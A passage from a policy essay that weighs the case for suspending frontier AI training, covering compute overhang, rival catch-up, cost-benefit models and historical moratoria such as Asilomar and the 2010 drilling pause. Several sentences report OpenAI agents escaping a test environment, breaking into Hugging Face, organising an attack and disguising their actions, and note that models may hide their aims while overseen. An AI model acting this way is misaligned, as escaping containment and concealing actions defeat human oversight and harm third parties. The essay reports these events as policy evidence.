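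A growing stock of chips also makes the ban harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a power that is six months behind when both sides stop. At first it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years of chip growth it would need less than six. This shrinking time requires closer monitoring, which in the paper's main example is worth its cost to both sides until month 18.9. If both also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting.

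The exact numbers are unreliable because they depend on assumed values for each country's interests. Still, they suggest that a five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would need much better monitoring, strict limits on new chips, or both.

### Rivals and hidden projects

A suspension that binds only some developers could let others take the lead, because the gap is small. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, while Amodei estimates six to twelve months. Maiwald and colleagues say that models with published weights are also only a few months behind closed ones.

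However, a rival six months behind may need longer than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Much of the rival's progress comes from the leader, through distillation, published methods and theft, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Lifland and colleagues use this argument to support pacing American companies even without a treaty, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

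*Agreements Have a Clock* quantifies the argument with a model in which the follower makes some progress each month through its own research and closes about a tenth of the gap with the leader by copying. Copying initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and the follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. The paper's parameters imply that the follower's own research starts at only about an eighth of the leader's speed.

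These numbers do not prove that Chinese progress depends on American models. Gan derived the 81 per cent, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's assumptions that the follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch up. Compute also matters a great deal, since a follower with as much of it as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Other sources also describe copying as important, though they don't measure it either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of keeping the gap to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. Anthropic, in an essay on the two countries' positions in 2028, asks policymakers to disrupt the distillation of American models, though it also has a commercial reason to want that. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies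 for the US and China*, Chinese companies have concentrated on getting more out of each chip because they have fewer and poorer ones. This weakens the argument, since that experience would help them continue without an American model to follow.

A country's lead over its rival limits how long it can stop on its own. In what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause", the leader waits until it is about to build dangerous AI, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. With today's gap, the United States could stop for well under a year. It would also have to judge correctly how far along both it and its rival are.

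Waiting until late to slow down also risks letting a less careful rival catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests several domestic rules in a scenario where a foreign rival keeps racing. Two of them, a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that companies may use only older models for research, reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that anyone does. Both slow the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up by building a very capable model of its own. Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the two were equally careful, losing the lead would matter less for safety, though it might still matter a great deal for national security.

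Some work could also continue secretly in the countries that stop, or move abroad. In the 2023 debate Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, predicted that illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries that had not paused, perhaps working remotely from home. Chip registers and checks on remote customers would limit illegal renting. A project as large as Astra's would be hard to hide, but smaller ones would be easier, particularly as methods improve. The secret work would probably be slower and smaller but have fewer safeguards. That is a real drawback, but it does not show that a ban would achieve nothing.

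### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was supposed to help. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. Belrose thought that a pause limiting researchers to GPT-4 would have let them study only models that developers already controlled fairly well. Belrose thought the years before capable language models supported this view, because researchers had relied on theory and developed ideas that turned out to be useless or misleading. Requiring government permits for safety experiments would have slowed the work even more.

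Others in the debate disputed both the history and the optimism, according to Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right, and had even described something like the direction of modern research. Steven Byrnes and others doubted that a model's good behaviour is strong evidence of its aims, since a model with other aims might still behave well while people had power over it. The participants did not settle the question. David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, concluded that they disagreed mostly about what would happen, not what they valued. If he was right, evidence gathered since then should change some minds.

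Evidence since 2023 has weakened Belrose's objection in one respect. A freeze now would leave researchers with the models of late 2026, which give them far more to study than GPT-4 did. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, organised an attack and disguised some of their actions, so researchers now have real examples of such behaviour. Gan reports Amodei's view that today's models also make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

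A suspension would not help researchers with faults that appear only in stronger models. If a method controls today's agents but fails on agents twice as capable, researchers cannot discover this during the pause. They can look for warning signs as models grow from small to large, but the trend may not continue past the largest model they have. This is the strongest remaining part of Belrose's case. More time alone would not resolve the problem, but resuming training in small steps, with long tests at each one, would.

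How much safety research a suspension stops also depends on its terms. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed inspectors' approval to train their filtered models, but each run would have been far below the size at which training is banned. Their fine-tuning attacks used roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of the cap on post-training. Experiments like these could continue, but testing the same filter on a new frontier model would need a license, and companies would have an obvious reason to describe ordinary development as a safety experiment to get one.

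### How the answer depends on who stops

In a commentary on an Anthropic report, Fudan University notes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. The laboratory would fall behind without achieving its wider aim. The table compares a pause by one laboratory with an American suspension and a joint suspension.

| Objection | One company | United States | United States and China |
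|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods erode the limit | Rivals keep improving methods and add compute as well | Foreign research continues, with less American work to copy | Progress is slowest, and joint limits on research become possible |
| Chips and ideas cause a jump | Small effect on the frontier, since rivals have built the intermediate models | Larger, and it grows with the length of the ban | Largest, unless both sides limit new chips or the speed of resumption |
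| Work moves elsewhere | At once; the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart | The nearest rival draws level in about a year in Gan's scenario | Mainly to secret projects and third countries |
| Safety research loses its subjects | Only the company's own staff lack the newest models | American researchers may depend on foreign models | Nobody can lawfully study a stronger model |

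The strength of each objection depends on who stops, so a government cannot count all four at full strength against the same proposal. When a single company stops, its rivals take the lead but also build the intermediate models that researchers want to study. Much less work moves elsewhere when both countries stop, but the stock of unused chips is then at its largest.

A pause by one company can make its own work safer, but it hardly satisfies premise 2 if the danger comes from the whole industry. An American suspension satisfies the premise for some months, perhaps most of a year, if copying accounts for much of China's progress. A joint suspension offers the most time, probably one to three years before better methods and growing stocks of chips make tighter rules necessary, but it depends on an agreement that may never begin. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that continued racing is a stable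 outcome even when both countries would gain from stopping, because neither wants to stop alone. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would make a joint suspension possible if both governments came to want one.

### Which objections also apply to targeted controls

Better training methods weaken targeted controls too. A compute threshold that only triggers safety tests misses a larger number of dangerous models each year, just as a cap does. Filtering and classifiers work only if the developer uses them, and as training becomes cheaper, more people can train a capable model without them.

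Neither an American suspension nor American targeted controls would bind Chinese companies. But a suspension would use up the American lead, while adding a classifier delays a developer only slightly. Someone who mainly fears losing that lead therefore has a good reason to prefer targeted controls.

Compute overhang is mainly an objection to a suspension, because targeted controls usually let training continue. A rule that blocks a company's next model until the company improves its security could still cause a small version of the same jump if the company accumulated chips during a long wait. The need to study stronger models is also mainly an objection to a suspension, although restricted release can keep independent researchers from studying the most capable ones.

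## Weighing the costs of a suspension against the harm it averts

Premise 4 is that the harm a suspension averts outweighs its cost. This can be false even if the suspension reduces the danger. To test the premise, a government needs to know the suspension's cost, the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size), and how well the best targeted control would work.

### What a suspension costs

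The greatest harm from a suspension is probably the delay of benefits that only better models would bring. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths and a suspension delayed that by one year, about 6 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. In a world of roughly 8.3 billion people, the suspension would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.075 percentage points.

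These benefits are still forecasts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting in August that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to the world.

Investors would lose money too. Kahn's figures imply that in May they valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annual revenue ($965 billion against $47 billion). That revenue comes from existing models, but investors were paying mainly for growth they expected from later ones. A suspension could therefore destroy much of a company's market value while its sales continued. Most of that loss shouldn't be counted separately, because it is investors' valuation of the delayed benefits, plus profits the company hoped to take from rivals. The additional losses are idle staff and equipment, and the projects that other businesses postpone because they don't know when training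 will resume. Companies can recover part of these losses by using their training chips to serve customers.

Enforcement costs money and reduces privacy. The government must pay inspectors and keep a register of chips, and companies must open their data centres, and perhaps their customers' requests, to inspection. Brookings expected an American moratorium to rely on companies and universities certifying their own compliance, which would be cheap but would catch few violations without a whistleblower.

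Officials who grant exceptions to a suspension gain power over a valuable technology. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian into military hands, reducing openness and increasing the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power.

All these costs depend heavily on whether people can go on using the models they already have.

| | Use of existing models continues | Use stops as well |
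|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Better tools arrive later | Researchers also lose their present tools |
| Business | Companies lose growth and new products | Companies lose current revenue, and customers must reorganise their work |
| Computer security | Defenders go without stronger models | Defenders lose the models they use to find flaws, while criminals keep stolen or published ones |
| Enforcement | Inspectors must tell training from inference | Inspectors can check that chips have no power, but far more people have a reason to cheat |
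| Power | Owners of the best models keep their position | Anyone with an exemption has an ability that others lack |

The British government takes the costs in the last column seriously. According to Kahn, who cites the Financial Times, it began to assess what Britain would lose without access to American frontier models. The Fable 5 order in June had raised fears that even a short interruption could reduce productivity and expose companies to cyberattacks.

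Officials who at first let people use existing models during a suspension may later have to restrict that use to keep the models from speeding up AI research. A government should therefore estimate the costs in the last column before it suspends training.

### Whether limits protect the leading companies

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now chair of his council of science advisers, has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". In August 2026 Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted long queues for approval and argued that only Anthropic could easily comply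 with the rules it wanted.

After Amodei called for slower development in September, Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier. He wrote that they don't need to suspend antitrust law, replace product liability with an approval process, or have evaluators police competitors who are further behind. He added that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail, a remark The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* (2026) also reports.

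Some people who want regulation share part of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, according to Kahn. Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Clark defended such thresholds in the same way in 2025, according to The Decoder. Albergotti thinks both men are sincerely concerned about safety. That answers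 the attack on their motives, but Anthropic could still profit from rules it supports for safety reasons.

The effect on competition depends on the rule. An approval process puts small companies at a disadvantage because large ones can spread its fixed costs over more customers. Exempting small companies largely solves that problem, but it would not work for a broad suspension. Under a ban on training anything larger than today's best models, followers could catch up and the leaders would lose their advantage. Under a much lower ceiling, such as the one in the MIRI treaty, a newcomer could not lawfully train a model to match those the leaders already sell. An exemption for small training runs would not help a small company, because it would need a large run to compete with the leaders.

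A low ceiling would therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition far more than Amodei's plan, which he says would not halt training. A government that imposes one should expect to regulate these companies' prices or make them license their models, and it should count any remaining monopoly profit as a cost of the suspension.

Kahn defends regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison works for an approval process, in which an inspector closes only the dirty kitchens. It is of little use for judging a broad suspension, which would be like closing the clean kitchens along with the dirty ones.

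Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without making it wait for approval. But it protects poorly against catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and pays only after people have been harmed. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would take a large part of even Anthropic's value.

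Sacks is right that either company could stop alone. If they agreed to stop together, they might break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. Their competitors could also continue, including the Chinese companies that Sacks himself doubts would join a global agreement.

### When the less effective control is better

Suppose the expected loss from further training is 100, in whatever unit the government prefers. A suspension averts all of it at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 70. A targeted control costs only 5 but averts a share e of the loss, so it gains 100e − 5. It does better than the suspension if

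100e − 5 > 70, or e > 0.75.

A control that averts 80 per cent of the loss is less effective than the suspension, but its net gain of 75 makes it better overall. Switching to the suspension would avert a further loss of 20 at an extra cost of 25.

A court that demanded equal effectiveness would instead dismiss the control at the necessity step, because the control leaves a loss of 20 that the suspension would avert. If the court then compared the suspension only with inaction, the suspension would also pass the balancing step, since it gains 70, and the government would have passed the whole test with the worse option.

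If the expected loss is 1,000 and the costs stay the same, the suspension has a net benefit of 970, and the control must avert more than 97.5 per cent of the loss to do better. The control that averts 80 per cent now has a net benefit of only 795. Switching from it to the suspension still costs an extra 25 but averts a further 200 of the expected loss.

The general rule also allows for a suspension that averts only part of the loss. If the loss is L, the suspension averts a share s at cost C, and the control costs c, then the control is better when

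e > s − (C − c) ÷ L.

| Expected loss | Share the suspension averts | Net gain from the suspension | Share the control must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 70 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 970 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 60% | 30 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 570 | 57.5% |

The lower rows are more realistic because secret projects and better methods would make any suspension partly ineffective. If a government assumes that a suspension would work perfectly but a targeted control would not, it will hold the control to far too high a standard.

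Uncertainty about the size of the loss has the opposite effect. Suppose the government thinks losses of 100 and 1,000 are equally likely. The average loss is 550, so a control must avert more than 95.5 per cent of it to be better than a perfect suspension. That is much closer to the requirement for a loss of 1,000 than for a loss of 100, so officials who take the danger seriously but can't measure it will tend to reject imperfect controls.

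A government should call a control "unavailable" only if nobody can put it in place in time. The same control, averting 90 per cent of the danger, can be good enough when the loss is 100 and inadequate when it is 1,000. Officials who reject it in the second case are making a judgement about the stakes, and they should say so. They should also publish their estimates of the loss, the costs of the control and of a suspension, and the share of the danger each would avert, so that critics can dispute them.

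### Models of growth and danger

Several economists have asked how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI system. Each year consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a risk δ that humanity ends. Society should continue until

v = g ÷ δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People become less willing to gamble as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption means less to them, so v rises over time. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, which makes v about 6 today. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, society should stop immediately when the yearly risk is above about 1.7 per cent (10 ÷ 6).

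Below that level, the answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. The table gives Jones's results for growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

| γ | Years society should run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
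| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and enormous wealth justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Jones finds one major exception. If AI also helps people live much longer, large risks can become acceptable again, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer.

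In this simple model the yearly risk never falls, so there is no reason to pause and resume later. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's work to pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind those results. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Jones also treats stopping as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops advancing remains exposed to them. Suppose existing technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until people develop a defence. The total risk is about 18 per cent if that takes 20 years and just under 10 per cent if it takes 10. Faster growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the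 lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Aschenbrenner warned in the paper's first version, in 2020, that even short-term stagnation could do lasting harm.

Developing new technology can also be dangerous. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same risky experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk from them. But if doing them twice as fast more than doubles the yearly risk, the total rises. That may well be true of AI, since a company that trains a new model every few months has less time to study each one.

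The result doesn't easily apply to a suspension of training. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A suspension slows one technology and lets the rest of the economy grow, so people could still become richer and develop other defences. But they would lose the protection that better AI might have provided against existing dangers.

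In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that the research treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. Competing companies and states may spend too little on safety however rich they become. Another version of *Existential Risk and Growth* accepts that extreme enough policy failures can cancel the benefit of acceleration.

### Bostrom's two answers

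Bostrom has published two very different answers to how long to wait. In the first, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last a billion years or more, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. The argument assumes that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today, that new people can replace those who die during the delay, and that the delay would not make the eventual civilisation worse.

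Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only the benefits and harms to people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it, launching it increases their expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. At that threshold, a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, about the same as the 40 they would have without it.

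When people can wait, the trade-off is between dying before the launch and dying because of it. Let p be the risk of an immediate launch, and let r be the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to several cases.

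| Risk of launching now | Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses very quickly, and it is pointless if progress is very slow and the initial risk is not extreme. Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the remaining risk at which people should launch does not depend on the initial risk. With progress of 10 per cent a year, that remaining risk is nearly 19 per cent, which most people would find shockingly high.

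Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. This is an argument against suspending training now, but it depends on a company being able to hold a finished system safely while studying it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and thieves could copy a finished system's weights.

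In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he left out the effect on future generations and that other factors are important too. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, even though Bostrom's model generally gives older people more reason to want an early launch.

### The value of learning before deciding

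In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on natural land when its value in its natural state is uncertain. They showed that because the land cannot be restored after building, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This is true even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because the planner may learn something that changes the decision. Jones cites similar work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that society may do best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

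Suppose continued training has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 150. The expected result is 18 − 15 = 3, so training seems worthwhile. Now suppose the government can suspend training, at a loss of 5, and learn which outcome would occur. It resumes training only if that would bring the gain, so the expected result is 18 − 5 = 13. If the government learns nothing from the suspension, the expected result is 3 − 5 = −2, and it should not have suspended training.

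A suspension therefore has hardly any option value unless people use it to learn, through safety research or testing. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is unknown and developers repeat a test as safety work progresses. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

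### A pause that never ends

This argument for waiting assumes that the government can later allow training to resume. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, argued that it might never do so. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett gave examples of moratoriums that lasted and others that ended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a permanent withdrawal. A 1958 moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning remain. But scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (genes combined from different organisms), and the American government lifted its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. In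 both cases, officials had first drawn up narrower rules. These examples are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a suspension is to end, but they suggest that it is more likely to end if someone is developing rules to replace it.

Barnett thinks AI would be especially hard to release from a ban. Nobody can prove that a new model is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions. The stock of chips also grows during a pause, so lifting the pause looks more dangerous each year. Bostrom adds that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) notes that interested parties may spend money to keep an agreement in force after development has become safe. He also notes that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed states criteria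 for ending the agreement entirely.

Suppose that, in the numerical example, the probability that training never resumes even after good news is q. Waiting then gains 18 × (1 − q) − 5, which is better than the 3 from continuing unless q is above about 56 per cent. That threshold is higher than Barnett's whole range, though he estimated the chance of a long restriction by any route, not the chance that a particular pause becomes permanent. The threshold also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 100 instead of 150, continuing would gain 8, and waiting would be worse if q were above about 28 per cent.

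A long ban would also need increasingly intrusive enforcement. Barnett estimated that the price of computation halves every two to three years, so even if an international ban made chips 11 times as expensive, prices might return to their old level within about a decade. He thought a ban lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state. A suspension of a year or two would not, so this objection applies only to long bans.

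The most effective kind of suspension is also the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom points out that a company's pause loses its purpose once competitors catch up. A worldwide agreement with good inspection leaves nobody outside it to catch up, so it could last indefinitely. An expiry date helps but doesn't remove the risk, since Germany's moratorium had one and still became permanent.

### Why the answers differ so much

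Under the rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), people should delay deployment as long as safety work raises their chance of success at a faster proportional rate than other dangers reduce their chance of surviving until deployment. The choice of whose survival to count therefore greatly affects how long to wait.

The next table applies Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 20 per cent, using three estimates of the yearly danger of waiting. His own estimate of 2.5 per cent assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and die at a constant rate. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number, which is lower because most people alive today are fairly young. The middle row uses the actual death rate. The last row counts only the survival of civilisation, and assumes a 0.1 per cent chance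 each year that wars, pandemics or other disasters will end it, until superintelligence removes that danger.

| Yearly danger of waiting | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.75%, the present death rate | No wait | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1%, other threats to civilisation | 79 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |

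The waits in the middle row are slightly too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. All the waits are delays before launching superintelligence, so they don't translate directly into the length of a training suspension. Even so, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, replacing Bostrom's death rate with the actual one lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years, so much of the apparent case for haste comes from his simplified death rate.

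The pace of safety work matters just as much. If it cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, people who care only about the living and people who care about all future generations disagree by almost 80 years about how long to wait. If it halves the risk every year, they disagree by less than five years, and both would wait at least two and a half. Nobody has measured the pace, but a government can influence it. A suspension that moves chips and staff to safety research is therefore much easier to justify to people with different moral views than one that only halts training.

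## How a suspension should start, narrow and end

Under premise 5, a suspension gives way to a narrower measure once one is ready. In practice, this depends on the suspension's terms, including what starts it, who reviews it and what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. Scientists and governments have faced these questions before, in genetics, aviation, oil drilling and virology.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

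In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually grew the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. By the summer of 1973, researchers had given *E. coli* genes that made it resistant to an antibiotic, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards.

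In July 1974, eleven biologists replied for the Academy in a letter to *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

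The missing control was a way to keep the new organisms inside the laboratory, with stricter measures for riskier work. To develop one, the biologists used the same letter to ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium.

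About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to let most of the work proceed under one of four levels of containment. The lowest required ordinary laboratory hygiene, and the highest required airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. Experiments remained off limits if they used DNA from highly dangerous germs, used toxin genes, or involved large cultures (over 10 litres) that could make harmful products. The participants wanted the standards to be strictest at the start and to change as researchers learned more. They also realised they could breed bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

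NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter (NIH, 1976). They combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The first version applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but NIH paid for most of the work and could withhold its money. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed.

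Relaxing the guidelines took longer than ending the moratorium. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, recalls a long struggle to revise them that ended only in December 1978. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, still described the risks as hypothetical. The biologists had therefore halted some experiments for about seven months, and followed strict rules for several years, because of a danger that turned out to be small, though they could not have known that in 1974.

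### Ash, oil wells and viruses

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over Europe, and aviation authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for most of a week. In earlier incidents ash had stopped every engine on an airliner, so the accepted rule was to avoid it entirely. Forecasters could predict where the ash would drift, but regulators and engine makers had never agreed how much an engine could safely take in. With the aircraft grounded, they agreed on concentration limits within days. Authorities could then leave some areas open, require extra precautions in others and close only those with the most ash.

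The same month, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. In May, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on new deep-water drilling because it did not know which other rigs had similar weaknesses and had no adequate rules for checking. Companies that supplied the rigs sued. In June, a federal judge in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* blocked the moratorium while the case continued.

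The judge accepted that the department could suspend drilling, but he found its reasons did not support so broad an order. The department's safety report concentrated on one accident and did not explain why the other rigs were dangerous too. The report also seemed to treat "deep water" as starting deeper than the order did. There was no sign that officials had considered suspending individual rigs until each complied with new safety rules.

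The department replaced its order with a second suspension, which gave fuller reasons and defined the drilling it covered by type of equipment instead of water depth. It lifted this suspension in October, ahead of schedule, after issuing stricter rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. Officials then approved very few deep-water wells for several months, and the industry complained that the moratorium had continued in practice.

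An American agency that suspended AI training would face the same objections. If it stopped every run above 10²⁵ FLOP because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it would have to explain why one company's badly isolated test made other companies' training dangerous, why the limit was 10²⁵, and why it could not suspend only the model at fault, as OpenAI did. Congress would not have to give such reasons in a statute.

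In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. Scientists had argued about them for several years, and a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer prompted the government to act. It had no agreed procedure for deciding which experiments were worth the risk.

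Funding agencies could exempt urgent work during the pause, and some projects resumed early. The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced expert review of each proposal likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The review didn't settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

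The table compares the four suspensions with one of AI training.

| Suspension | Who could stop the work | How people could judge the danger | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The biologists themselves, with NIH as their main funder | Tests of whether altered bacteria survive outside the laboratory | Rival companies train with private money; no test can show that a stolen model is harmless |
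| European airspace, 2010 | A small number of aviation authorities | Ash concentration | No instrument measures dangerous ability; ash settles by itself, but chips and methods accumulate |
| Deep-water drilling, 2010 | The federal department that licensed every well | Inspection of equipment | No American agency licenses training; nobody can inspect a model before it exists |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Federal funding agencies | Expert review of a particular virus and a planned change | Frontier training does not depend on grants; developers cannot predict a model's abilities from the plan for training it |

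In each case, one authority or a few could stop most of the work that worried them. Nobody has that power over AI training worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, far more people than had to be persuaded at Asilomar. A biologist who observed the moratorium risked losing a discovery to a rival, whereas an AI company that suspended training could lose much of its business.

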